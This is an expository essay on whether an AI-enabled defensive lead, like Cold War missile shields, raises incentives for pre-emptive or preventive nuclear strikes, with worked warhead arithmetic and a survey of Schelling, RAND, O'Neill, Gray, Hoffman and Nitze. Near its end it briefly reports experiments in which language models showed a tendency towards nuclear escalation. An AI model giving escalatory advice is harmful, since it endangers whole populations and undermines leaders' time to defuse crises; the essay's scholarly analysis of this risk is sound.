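# AI-enabled defensive leads and the incentive to strike first

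## Why a better defence can look like a threat

An AI-enabled defensive lead is an advantage in artificial intelligence that lets one state protect itself against attack far better than its rivals can. The protection might cover cities, missile silos or computer networks, and it would probably last only until other states caught up. In this section, "the leader" is the state with the lead, and "the rival" is a nuclear-armed state without it.

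Many nuclear strategists have been suspicious of defences, even though an interceptor that destroys an incoming missile kills nobody on the ground. They argue that peace between nuclear powers depends on each remaining vulnerable to devastating retaliation. A state that is no longer vulnerable may lose its main reason for restraint, and its rivals may see that change coming. Whether either side would then attack has long been disputed.

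### Second strikes and what a shield does to them

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Against a nuclear attack, the threat works only if enough weapons survive to carry it out. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, gave what became the standard account in a speech. *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967) describes an "assured-destruction capability" as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor "even after absorbing a surprise first strike". Strategists now usually call this a second-strike capability. McNamara used "first-strike capability" narrowly, to mean the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces in an attack, not just to shoot first. A counterforce strike is an attack on those forces meant to prevent or reduce retaliation.

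McNamara said that US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each. He estimated that 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry, which left more than 1,800 as the American margin of safety.

Those figures also give a rough idea of what a defence does to such a margin. Suppose the Soviet Union had built a missile defence and the United States had launched all 2,200 weapons. To keep the number of arrivals below 400, the defence would have had to stop more than 80 per cent of them. Now suppose Soviet forces had struck first and destroyed three quarters of the American weapons before launch. Only 550 would remain, and a defence that stopped 30 per cent would hold arrivals to 385. A mediocre defence is worth far more to the side that shoots first. (No sane leader would call 385 megaton-class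 explosions a tolerable result. The example shows the direction of the effect and nothing more.)

By this reasoning, even measures that only save lives can count as dangerous. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a US think tank critical of the doctrine, lists missile defence and civil-defence shelters among the things considered destabilising in Cold War thinking.

Strategists wanted to protect first-strike stability, a condition in which neither side would do better by striking first, even in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats it as the essence of strategic stability more broadly. He adds that war remains possible in a stable situation, but only as a deliberate choice over core interests. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) concluded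 that the types of weapons and how a state bases them matter more to first-strike stability than the totals, and that cutting numbers alone might even reduce it.

### Kinds of defence and kinds of attack

Whether a defence looks like a threat depends largely on what it protects. An area defence, such as a nationwide network of interceptors, protects a country and its cities, which weakens the other side's ability to retaliate. A site defence protects particular targets. A battery beside a field of missile silos, for example, preserves a country's own ability to retaliate. The term "shield" here means an area defence against nuclear missiles, whether partial or complete, and excludes batteries that cover only silos.

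The same missile defence can protect both a country's population and its missiles. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant* (1967), President Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow described a "thin" missile defence oriented towards China, and noted that it would also protect US Minuteman missiles against a Soviet attack to a significant degree. *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense*, a Heritage Foundation paper from the 1980s, argued that protecting the missiles might have to come before any stable move towards protecting the population.

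RAND's *Striking First* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of attack launched out of fear. In a pre-emptive attack, a state believes the enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first, as when Israel attacked Egypt in 1967. In a preventive attack, a state expects the balance of power to worsen and wants to fight before it does, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. The report lists the prospect that an opponent will gain a powerful new *defensive* capability among the usual causes of preventive attacks. International law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence but usually rejects preventive ones.

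Writers do not always distinguish preemption from prevention. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for both. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that the only state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, might "preemptively" attack before its rivals obtained their own. Such an attack would be preventive by RAND's definition.

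### What an AI-enabled lead could consist of

One possibility is that AI could make interceptors cheaper, by helping engineers design simpler ones or helping factories produce more of them. Price matters because an attacker can respond to a shield by building more missiles. Analysts therefore look at the cost-exchange ratio, the amount the defender must spend to cancel each dollar the attacker spends on offence. If that figure is above one dollar, the attacker can outbuild the shield for less money. McNamara thought offence was cheaper than defence. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, the American record of the 1967 summit at Glassboro, New Jersey, says the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, complained that he was still shocked by the comparison.

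A missile defence also has to identify its targets. A warhead coasting through space may travel among debris and decoys, and the defence has minutes to track every object and pick out the real weapons, a task engineers call discrimination. Machine learning is well suited to this kind of pattern recognition, but training data are hard to get. Horowitz points out that developers of AI for early warning would have to train it on simulations, since no large record of nuclear attacks exists. Much the same would apply to training AI to tell a warhead from an unfamiliar decoy.

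Software repair is the least visible component of a better defence. If a state's AI systems find and fix flaws in its own code before an enemy can exploit them, cyberattacks on its warning satellites, command networks and interceptors become much harder. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, list well-secured command networks among the ways new technology could calm a crisis, because leaders could still reliably convey their intentions to forces in the field. But the ability to find flaws can also be used offensively, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is a potent tool for undermining an opponent's cyber defences.

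Sensors can also serve both defence and attack. Horowitz describes drones that could follow mobile missile launchers on land, and sensors at maritime chokepoints that could give warning of passing submarines. He is not persuaded that either would work well enough for an attacker to rely on. But a rival would struggle to tell from outside whether such investments were meant to stop missiles in flight or to find them before launch. Given the arithmetic above, the two capabilities together would worry it more than a shield alone.

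### The transition window

The transition window is the period between the first signs of one side's defensive lead and the moment when rivals catch up or find a counter. It can open before any shield works, because signs of a lead are enough to start it. Judging when it has opened would be hard because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same programme and disagree about whether the window had opened. Its end is just as uncertain. Rivals might counter the lead with more missiles, better decoys or theft of the leader's AI, and Rendall and colleagues cite writers who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

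The idea predates the AI debate. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, looked forward to a "period of transition" in which non-nuclear defences would contribute more and more to deterrence. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces the passage. Nitze's plan paired those defences with radical reductions in offensive arms, but an AI lead might come without any agreement to make such reductions.

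RAND analysts Kent and DeValk examined whether such a transition had to be dangerous in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* (1986). They found that it could avoid any period of great incentive to strike first, provided the defences themselves could survive an attack. A stable transition was less likely if the defences were vulnerable, or if both superpowers kept deploying silo-destroying weapons without better protecting their own forces.

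While the leader's defensive advantage is growing, the rival's position worsens each month, so waiting favours the leader and the rival should have the stronger motive for a preventive strike. Once the lead has peaked and starts to shrink, waiting favours the rival, and the stronger motive should shift to the leader.

### Four incentives to strike first

Combining the two kinds of attack with the two states gives four distinct incentives.

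| | Preventive motive | Pre-emptive motive |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Attack while the shield still works, before rivals catch up or find a counter | Attack because the rival seems about to launch; each missile destroyed on the ground is one fewer for the shield to stop |
| **Rival** | Attack before the shield is complete, while retaliation can still get through | Attack because the leader seems about to strike, before the rival's own weapons are lost |

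Goldstein and Salib describe the leader's preventive motive. A government might have this motive without wanting conquest, simply because it fears becoming vulnerable again.

A rival could launch a preventive attack on data centres or on the defences under construction, rather than a nuclear strike on cities. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would go even that far, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might fail to eliminate the programme, and the two leading countries in AI development, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think states might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else and keep doing so.

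The pre-emptive motives take effect only in a crisis, and each can strengthen the other. Horowitz warns that states which lose confidence in their second-strike forces may feel pressure to use them early. A rival that readies its missiles for that reason will look to the leading state as if it is about to launch. The fear can have this effect even if it is mistaken.

A frightened rival also has options short of attack, some nearly as alarming. Goldstein and Salib mention spreading launch authority among more people, or installing "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. Both would make retaliation harder to prevent, but also make an accidental or rogue launch more likely.

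According to RAND, a state's decision whether to strike first depends on how certain the enemy's attack appears and how much better off the state would be if it struck first. A defensive lead directly changes the advantage of striking first, and the suspicion it arouses can change how certain an attack appears. Political drawbacks can still outweigh both considerations. In October 1973, Israel decided against a pre-emptive attack on Egypt despite what RAND considers sizeable military advantages.

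### From missile defence to AI

The dispute over whether missile defences are destabilising dates to the 1960s, and the American and Soviet positions later reversed. In February 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told reporters in London that defensive systems do not cause arms races and help prevent "the annihilation of people" (Anderson, 1967, *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*). At Glassboro that June, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, explained to a "bemused" Kosygin why such defences were destabilising (National Security Archive, 2021). In September McNamara warned that a heavy American system would drive the Soviets to build enough offensive weapons to cancel it, but in the same speech he approved a lighter system to defend against China (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). The superpowers limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic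 Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. When Reagan proposed a nationwide shield in 1983, the origin of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union" (Time, *Reagan for the Defense*). Time also saw a danger if either side neared deployment first. Since 2024, writers on AI have returned to the question of whether one side's technological lead could undermine deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligent AI could find and disable an adversary's nuclear weapons. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argued that a large AI lead could end the mutual vulnerability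 that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s.

The literature takes four main positions. The first is that a partial defence makes striking first advantageous, because it can stop what remains of an enemy's force after a first strike but could not stop the whole force. The second is that defences can steady deterrence. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, argues that a largely defenceless United States may lead adversaries to think a well-aimed attack would go unanswered. The third is that a lead is dangerous because it is short-lived, and a state that expects to become weaker has a reason to fight now. The fourth is that rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons despite an AI lead. The political scientist James Fearon contends that they could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

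## The case that a partial shield makes striking first pay

For most of the nuclear age the United States has chosen not to defend its cities against its strongest enemies. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) describes a policy of keeping the homeland "purposefully vulnerable" to large adversaries such as China and Russia, partly out of worry that a shield might frighten them into striking first in a crisis. That worry is based on a theory of how fear spreads between armed opponents and on arithmetic about how many warheads get through.

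### How fear feeds on fear

The theory comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether a small chance of surprise attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side reacts to the other's fear. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*.

The argument starts with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, which gives him a reason to shoot first. The householder can work this out, so he has a reason to shoot regardless of what the burglar originally wanted, and the burglar can work that out too. *Reciprocal fear and castle doctrine* (Sethi, 2012) quotes the passage containing this example in a discussion of American self-defence laws.

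Governments can get into the same position. Suppose state A has no wish to attack state B, but thinks there is a small chance that B will attack. B knows this and realizes that A might strike first out of fear. So B raises its estimate of the chance that A will attack, although A's wishes have not changed. A anticipates this and raises its own estimate in turn. Schelling asked whether this process could lead two rational players to attack even if they both understood it.

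*A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) describes Schelling's model, in which each side can attack or wait, and each fears that the other will attack irrationally. Schelling tracked the best available equilibrium as that fear grew. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Both sides do best if both wait, but waiting makes sense for a government only if it is confident enough that the other will wait too.

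Suppose a government expects to lose F if it strikes first and S if the enemy does. Let p be the probability it puts on an enemy attack, and count peace as no loss. Its expected loss is then F if it strikes and p × S if it waits, so striking looks better once p is greater than F/S.

The government would have to be almost certain of an attack before firing if F and S are nearly equal, but a faint suspicion is enough if F is a small fraction of S. The case against partial shields is that they shrink F much more than S.

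### Why a leaky shield works best after a first strike

Critics of missile defence in the 1980s often argued that a partial shield would be more useful against a retaliation already thinned by a first strike than against a full attack.

Suppose the leader and the rival have 1,000 warheads each, and a first strike by either leaves the other with 200. Without a shield, the leader receives 1,000 warheads if the rival strikes first and 200 if the leader does. Suppose the leader then gets a shield that can stop 180. If the rival strikes first, the shield stops 18 per cent of the attack, but 820 warheads still arrive and the leader's country is in ruins. If the leader strikes first, the shield stops 90 per cent of the retaliation and 20 warheads arrive.

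| Warheads the shield can stop | Arriving if the rival strikes first | Arriving if the leader strikes first | Suspicion of attack at which the leader does better to strike (F/S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | Above 20% |
| 180 | 820 | 20 | Above 2.4% |
| 200 | 800 | 0 | Any |
| 600 | 400 | 0 | Any |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | None: the order makes no difference |

Schelling's loop starts from the last column. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival will attack irrationally, and the rival thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the leader will. Without a shield, each government would strike only if it saw a risk above 20 per cent, so both wait. With a shield that stops 180, the leader's threshold falls to 2.4 per cent, which is below its 5 per cent estimate, so it strikes.

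The rival's own losses and its 20 per cent threshold have not changed. But the rival can repeat the leader's calculation, so it now expects an attack as a near certainty and should fire too. Neither government has become more aggressive or made a mistake. In this simple version, the fear also arises suddenly. Both governments are content to wait until one of them crosses its threshold, at which point both have reason to strike first.

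(The sum assumes that a government which decides to strike gets its blow in first. If both fire at once and luck decides who is first, the leader's threshold is 33 per cent without the shield and 4.8 per cent with it, and the story ends the same way.)

If the shield can stop 1,000 warheads, none reach the leader whichever side fires first, so the leader has no reason to strike early out of fear. It could still attack out of ambition, and the rival could not retaliate effectively, but that is not the motive Schelling described.

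The dangerous part of the transition is therefore in the middle, though exactly where depends on what one counts. Striking first cuts the number of warheads that reach the leader from 1,000 to 200 without a shield, and from 820 to 20 with a shield that stops 180. It saves the leader 800 arrivals in both cases, so by that measure the shield adds nothing to the gain from striking first. The argument also needs the premise that the difference between 200 explosions and 20 matters far more than the difference between 1,000 and 820.

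McNamara's estimate that 400 weapons would destroy half of Soviet industry gives some support for this. Suppose every further 400 would destroy half of what remained. Without a shield, the leader loses about 82 per cent of its industry if the rival strikes first and 29 per cent if the leader does, so striking first saves 53 percentage points. With a shield that stops 180 warheads, the losses are 76 and 3 per cent, and the saving is 72 points. The saving peaks at 75 points when the shield can stop 200, the number of warheads that survive the leader's first strike. It then declines, but stays above the no-shield figure until the shield can stop about 560. If the shield's capacity grew steadily from nothing to 1,000, striking first would save more than it did without a shield for over half of that period.

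All this rests on heavy simplifications. It assumes that every warhead works and hits something that matters, and that the rival does not launch its missiles while the leader's are on their way. It also assumes that only the leader has a shield, which performs exactly as claimed, is not attacked, and protects the leader's country but not its missiles. If both sides can stop 180 warheads, the situation is worse, because both have thresholds of 2.4 per cent and either can provoke the other to strike.

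The result depends most on the assumption that 200 warheads survive a first strike. If a first strike left the victim with 900 warheads, the leader would be hit by 820 if the rival struck first and 720 if the leader did. The leader's threshold would be 88 per cent, barely lower than the 90 per cent it would be without a shield. A partial shield is dangerous mainly when the other side's missiles are already easy to destroy. Schelling also gave priority to survivability, telling readers of a US Air Force magazine in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that a force that can survive attack guards against wars that start by pre-emption or false alarm.

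In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling also noted that limits on missile numbers can look quite different when surprise attack is the main concern. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile the attacker fires has an even chance of destroying one. To leave 100 survivors, the attacker must fire 200 missiles at a force of 200, one at each, but 800 at a force of 400, two at each. So a limit that cut both sides' arsenals could make surprise attack easier.

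The same calculation can include a shield. If the attacker can stop 100 missiles, the victim needs 200 surviving missiles to land 100. An attacker facing 400 missiles then needs to fire only 400 to reduce the victim's force to 200, which is 400 fewer than it would need to fire without the shield.

### What the models of the 1980s found

This doctrine owed little to mathematics. O'Neill found almost no cases of early strategists deriving their conclusions from game theory, though Schelling's model of first strikes was one of the few exceptions. Most of the formal work came after Reagan proposed a nationwide shield in 1983. By 1988 there were about three dozen quantitative papers on whether defences in space would increase the temptation to strike, according to a count O'Neill cites.

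One of the more careful analyses is O'Neill's (1987) *A Measure for Crisis Instability with an Application to Space-Based Antimissile Systems*, which defined crisis instability as the danger of war arising from each side's fear that the other is about to attack. O'Neill set out criteria that any measure of it should satisfy and derived an index from game-theoretic axioms. He then modelled a simple nuclear exchange, varied the weapons, and added a space-based missile defence, both with and without submarines in the forces. Defences tended to harm stability. The only exceptions were cases in which the defences were very large and the side that struck first had no special advantage in attacking the other's defences.

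The requirement for size fits the table above, where the leader's reason to fire first disappears only when the shield can handle a full attack. The requirement for survivability covers a risk the table leaves out. If satellites or radars are easy to destroy, a first strike can remove the enemy's shield along with its missiles, so the side that waits risks losing both. Paul Nitze made survivable defences one of his conditions for deployment for much the same reason.

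Kent and Thaler approached the problem as force planners. Their 1989 RAND paper, *First-Strike Stability*, defines its subject as a condition in which "neither superpower perceives the other as motivated" by the two sides' forces to strike first in a crisis. The definition includes Schelling's loop because it concerns what each side believes about the other. For each side, their index divides the cost of going first by the cost of going second, then combines the two ratios into one figure. The further a ratio is below one, the more that side gains by going first. In the worked example, the leader's ratio falls from 0.2 to 0.024 when it acquires the small shield.

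Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, then added missile defences to the method. They judged stability between the superpowers to be robust at the time, and found that a nationwide defence on either side, competing with the other's offensive forces, would generally erode it. They thought defences might be good enough to handle an accidental or unauthorised launch, or an attack by a third country, but still too weak to upset the balance between the superpowers. The planned American build-up of defences, known as Phase I, seemed to go beyond that level.

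Kent and Thaler also concluded that any attempt to move to a world dominated by defences would depend on both sides keeping effective bombers. A shield against ballistic missiles does not stop aircraft, so in the example, bombers that take off in time preserve some ability to retaliate while the shield passes through its dangerous middle range.

These results are consistent with the stable path through the transition that Kent and DeValk found, because that path depended on defences that could survive an attack. If both the defences and the missiles are hard to destroy, a first strike does not reduce the retaliation much, and a partial shield gives little reason to strike first. Such a path is plausible only if both governments would protect their forces before, or at least while, they protected their cities. RAND published another study of the question in the same year, Wilkening and Watman's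 *Strategic defenses and first-strike stability* (1986).

*Crisis stability of space-based defenses*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, goes further and reverses the usual result. It considers reduced arsenals made up mostly of submarine-launched missiles, with space-based interceptors defending them. The interceptors increase stability in this case because more land-based missiles and aircraft survive a first strike. This result depends on dropping the worked example's assumption that the shield does not protect its owner's missiles. It also depends on most of the force being at sea, where a first strike has trouble reaching it. A land-based rival facing a leader with a shield would be in a much worse position.

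The incentive to strike first may return even after both sides have built nearly perfect shields. In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), the political scientist Charles Glaser argued that if both superpowers had such shields, the situation would be fragile. A modest advance in penetrating the other's shield could be decisive, whereas a few more warheads getting through change very little when each side can already destroy the other many times over. Both sides would therefore have strong reasons to look for such an advance and to fear that the other had found one. In the worked example, a rival that found a way to get 100 warheads past the perfect shield would put the leader back in the dangerous range, because 100 would arrive if the leader waited and none if the leader struck first.

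*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) finds a similar hump in a model without missiles, where two states choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has an intermediate one, partly because deterring attack in that case takes a great deal of arming. This mechanism differs from thinned retaliation, so the model only loosely supports the claim about shields, but it does show that a shift towards defence need not make states steadily safer.

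O'Neill thought that many of the three dozen papers from the 1980s contained "fatal inconsistencies" because they used the wrong technique on a game-theoretic problem. Older strategic writing often assumed a probability that the enemy would attack, when that probability should follow from the enemy's own situation. In the example, a model that did this would keep the leader's estimate at 5 per cent even after the shield had given the rival a good reason to fire, and so would miss the effect it was supposed to measure.

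Still, O'Neill's own index and Kent and Thaler's method take quite different approaches, and both indicate that limited nationwide defences usually strengthen the incentive to strike first. The main exceptions, Kent and DeValk's path and the Los Alamos result, involve forces or defences that are hard to destroy. Together, these results are decent evidence about the direction of the incentive, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone would act on it.

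### Would a government act on the difference?

If the risk of attack is 5 per cent, a leader who waits faces a 95 per cent chance that nothing happens and a 5 per cent chance that 820 warheads arrive, for an average of 41. If the leader strikes first, 20 arrive for certain. Striking first gives the lower average, but it means accepting twenty nuclear explosions at home, and killing a great many people abroad, to avoid an attack that would probably never have come. It is hard to picture many leaders doing this. Averaging over outcomes is reasonable for an insurance company, but a government that waits and is not attacked has lost nothing.

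The formula treats p as a fixed number, but a government that waits can also reduce the risk by telephoning its opponent, standing some forces down or offering a concession. In one of the later models in O'Neill's survey, by Barry Nalebuff, an event in a crisis raises each side's suspicions until they settle at a new level. In another, Robert Powell set out assumptions under which two fully informed sides would never be tempted to strike. We cannot tell from the number of arriving warheads which model is closer to a real crisis.

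The leader also can't be sure the shield will work, because no one can test it against a real attack beforehand. Suppose the leader thinks there is one chance in four that it would fail completely. The expected number of warheads arriving after its own first strike rises from 20 to 65, and its threshold rises from 2.4 to 7.5 per cent, so a 5 per cent fear that the rival will attack is no longer enough to justify striking first. The leader might also overestimate its first strike. If 400 of the rival's warheads survive instead of 200, then 220 arrive even if the shield works.

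The rival can also easily remove the advantage of striking first by launching its missiles on warning, before the leader's warheads land. The leader's strike then doesn't reduce the retaliation, and 820 warheads reach the leader whoever fires first. But this policy commits the rival to fighting a nuclear war on the evidence of its radars and satellites, so a false alarm could start one. The shield would then have raised the risk of war even though it gave the leader no reason to attack.

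Those who hold the classic view can accept most of this, because their concern is the worst hours of a crisis, when a government may think war more likely than not, rather than an ordinary week in which it puts the risk at 5 per cent. At even odds, a government with the shield would expect 410 warheads to land on average if it waited and 20 if it struck first. Both outcomes are catastrophes, but the gap between them might then matter a great deal. Without the shield, the figures would be 500 and 200, which also favour striking. The shield therefore strengthens a temptation that already exists in a crisis that severe, and extends it to crises in which the government would otherwise have waited, which is a narrower and more believable claim than "defences cause wars".

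### How AI enters the calculation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that states should not race to build AGI, partly because a race would worsen nuclear instability. They focus on threats to missiles before launch rather than on missile shields. AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to locate warheads, land-based missiles and submarines. Fast autonomous weapons could attack nuclear weapons or the systems that command them. Either development would make a first strike less likely to meet retaliation.

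Suppose better search and faster weapons cut the number of surviving warheads in the worked example from 200 to 50. With a shield that stops only 45 warheads, the leader would receive 955 if it were struck first and 5 if it struck first. The threshold falls to about half of one per cent, much lower than before, even though the shield is a quarter of the size. A state ahead in AI might therefore reach the dangerous middle range with modest defences.

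Horowitz doubts that an attacker could rely on AI to find that many missiles and submarines. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, citing earlier work by Geist and Lohn, point out that even the impression that AI can do this could undermine deterrence. A rival that believes its missiles are exposed has to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously, and the two expect nuclear powers to move towards hair-trigger alert as a result. Uncertainty about the other side's AI adds to the suspicion in Schelling's loop.

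They also worry that AI in military decision-making could give leaders less time to choose, which would increase the risk of error and make hotlines less useful. That weakens the best objection to the classic argument, since a government that waits needs time to reduce the danger through talks. They cite 2024 experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which language models showed a worrying tendency towards nuclear escalation, though the models of 2024 are a poor guide to later ones. They concede that AI could reduce the danger if developers trained it to give especially reliable or rational advice. But they think a race makes that less likely, because competing states would give less priority to reducing risks and have less time to negotiate or to calm a crisis.

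## The case that defences can steady deterrence

The shield in the worked example covered a country's cities. If the leader puts its interceptors around its missile silos instead, they have the opposite effect on the rival.

In the same example, each state has 1,000 warheads, of which 200 survive a first strike by the other. If site defences raise the number of the leader's surviving warheads from 200 to 600, a rival that strikes first receives 600 warheads in return, against 1,000 if it waits and the leader strikes. The rival's threshold for attacking out of fear therefore rises from 20 to 60 per cent. The leader's own threshold stays at 20 per cent, because site defences do not protect its cities. Schelling's loop then reduces the danger for both states, because a leader who can see that the rival gains little by striking has less reason to strike first.

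Even mediocre interceptors help a good deal. In Schelling's example, each missile has an even chance of destroying its target, so an attacker must fire 800 missiles to cut a force of 400 to 100. If site defences stop half of the incoming missiles, each missile's chance falls to one in four, and the attacker needs a little over 1,900.

Missiles that survive are useless if nobody is left to order their launch, so supporters also want to protect command posts. After Reagan proposed his shield, Fred Hoffman led a panel of outside experts on its strategic uses. *Ballistic Missile Defenses and U.S. National Security* (Hoffman, 1983) suggested that early defences of the American homeland should cover command and communications centres first. In *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, a posthumous collection that includes testimony to Congress from the 1980s, the strategist Colin Gray (2026) spoke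 of gaining "vital minutes" for such sites. Those minutes would ease the pressure to launch on warning, because a president who expects still to be in contact with the missile force in half an hour can wait to see whether the warning is correct.

Most critics of missile defence can accept this argument, but it is a case for site defence, and many supporters wanted a nationwide system. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study for the US Congress, reproduces a March 1985 speech in which a Reagan administration official complained about colleagues who put silo protection first. The official said that if their arguments prevailed, the president's objective was lost. Hoffman's panel tried to satisfy both camps by treating the early defences as the lower layers of a later nationwide system. That answers the official's complaint, but it would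 hardly reassure a rival, who would see the first batteries being built as part of that larger system.

### What an attacker cannot know

Supporters also argue that a leaky area defence can deter, because an attacker needs to know which targets it will destroy. Hoffman imagined a defence with four layers, each with an even chance of stopping a warhead, so about 6 per cent of warheads would get through all four. If the Soviet Union fired 5,000 warheads at American cities, about 300 would get through, which Hoffman accepted would be a catastrophe.

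For an attack on military targets, by contrast, Hoffman estimated that the attacker would have to send at least 30 warheads at a single command post, and two or three times as many for high confidence. If the layers work independently, 30 warheads give about an 86 per cent chance that at least one arrives, and 72 give 99 per cent. An attacker with 5,000 warheads and 500 targets can send only ten at each, so it should expect to destroy slightly under half of the targets, without knowing which ones. The defender can add to this uncertainty by secretly concentrating its interceptors on a few sites, since the attacker must then treat every site as well defended.

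Hoffman thought the effect would be greatest on small attacks. Soviet planners might have hoped to block American reinforcements to Europe by hitting a few ports and airfields with nuclear weapons, while holding back the rest of their force to deter a reply. A handful of missiles would be enough if the targets were undefended, but defences would force the Soviets to fire a far larger salvo, which Washington might not treat as a limited attack.

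Gray drew from this the broader rule that Soviet planners should never have a plausible theory of victory. He accepted the premise of the thinned-retaliation argument, that a first strike should do better against defences than a second strike. But he called the conclusion the view of "mad systems analysts", because a strike that does better may still not do well enough to justify starting a nuclear war. This is a good reply, but it is weaker in a crisis where both governments already think war is likely.

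Gray also mocked critics for predicting both that the shield would be a technical fiasco and that it would threaten stability. He was wrong to see a contradiction, because a shield that stops 180 warheads is nearly useless against 1,000 but nearly perfect against 200. Hoffman's panel warned that a defence which worked well up to some size of attack and then failed quickly might reduce stability if the offensive forces beside it were vulnerable.

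Both men were also much more worried about a Soviet missile defence than an American one. Gray thought it important to prevent the Soviet Union from deploying a nationwide defence first, because its leaders might use it for intimidation. Hoffman's panel expected "disastrous consequences" from a one-sided Soviet deployment. Their main reason for treating the two countries differently was that they believed Soviet aims were aggressive and American aims were not. A Soviet planner would have believed the opposite. An AI-enabled lead is one-sided by definition, so on this point the views of two committed supporters of missile defence are evidence for their opponents' case.

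### A single missile, or a few

A government that loses a city to a stray missile may have very little time to decide whether to believe the other side's explanation, but if an interceptor destroys the missile first, the government has time to investigate. Gray thought this protection would matter most in an acute crisis, when both sides' forces are on alert and an accidental or unauthorised launch is more plausible.

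One objection is that a thin defence can grow, and Kent and Thaler's reply was, in effect, to keep it small. But whether a defence is thin depends on who faces it. One that stops 40 warheads barely matters to a state with 1,000, but it negates the entire deterrent of a state with 30. Supporters usually regard that as the purpose when the state with the smaller arsenal is hostile, though that state has every reason to see it as the loss of its second-strike capability.

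Convincing defences would also make it safer for both sides to disarm, because cheating would be less rewarding. In 1983 Gray told Congress that another twenty or thirty Soviet warheads would make no difference at the arsenal sizes of the time, but that the same number in a hidden store would be enough to intimidate the world if both sides had signed a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. He concluded that the United States could sign a treaty for drastic cuts only if it already had convincing defences.

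### The moral argument

In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) granted that the threat of retaliation had worked for more than three decades, but asked whether free people could live without depending on it. Gray made a moral case for defences, arguing that a government has an absolute duty to protect its people and that threatening to defeat an enemy's weapons is morally better than threatening to kill its population. He also argued that a shield should make war less likely and would reduce the damage if war came anyway. Keith Payne, who wrote the foreword to Gray's collection, recalls Gray's conviction that planning for the failure of deterrence was prudent and could itself help to prevent war.

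Civilians would still be under threat after a shield was built. Gray himself expected both superpowers to keep substantial offensive arsenals through the transition and perhaps beyond it. Reagan conceded in the same speech that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy. The argument from consequences also depends on how a shield changes the chance of war, which is the dispute it is supposed to settle. If a shield halves the deaths in a nuclear war but more than doubles the chance of one, it increases the expected number of deaths. Gray's argument from duty holds up better against this objection, but the rival's government has the same duty to its own people and might cite it as a reason to stop the shield.

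### Nitze's conditions

Paul Nitze took these dangers more seriously than most supporters did. In a late 1984 paper quoted in *The Strategic Concept* (Cornell University Press), he warned that both superpowers already had "certain incentives to act quickly and decisively" with their forces in a crisis. In February 1985 he set three conditions for deploying any missile defence: it had to work, it had to survive a direct attack, and adding to it had to cost less than adding the offence needed to beat it.

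A White House fact sheet from June 1985, also reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, links the last two to familiar fears that a vulnerable defence would encourage an attack in a crisis and an expensive one would encourage the other side to build more missiles. If each additional Soviet warhead costs $10 million and the United States can counter it for $8 million, the United States can offset a $1 billion Soviet purchase of 100 warheads for $800 million. At those prices, the Soviets should eventually give up or negotiate.

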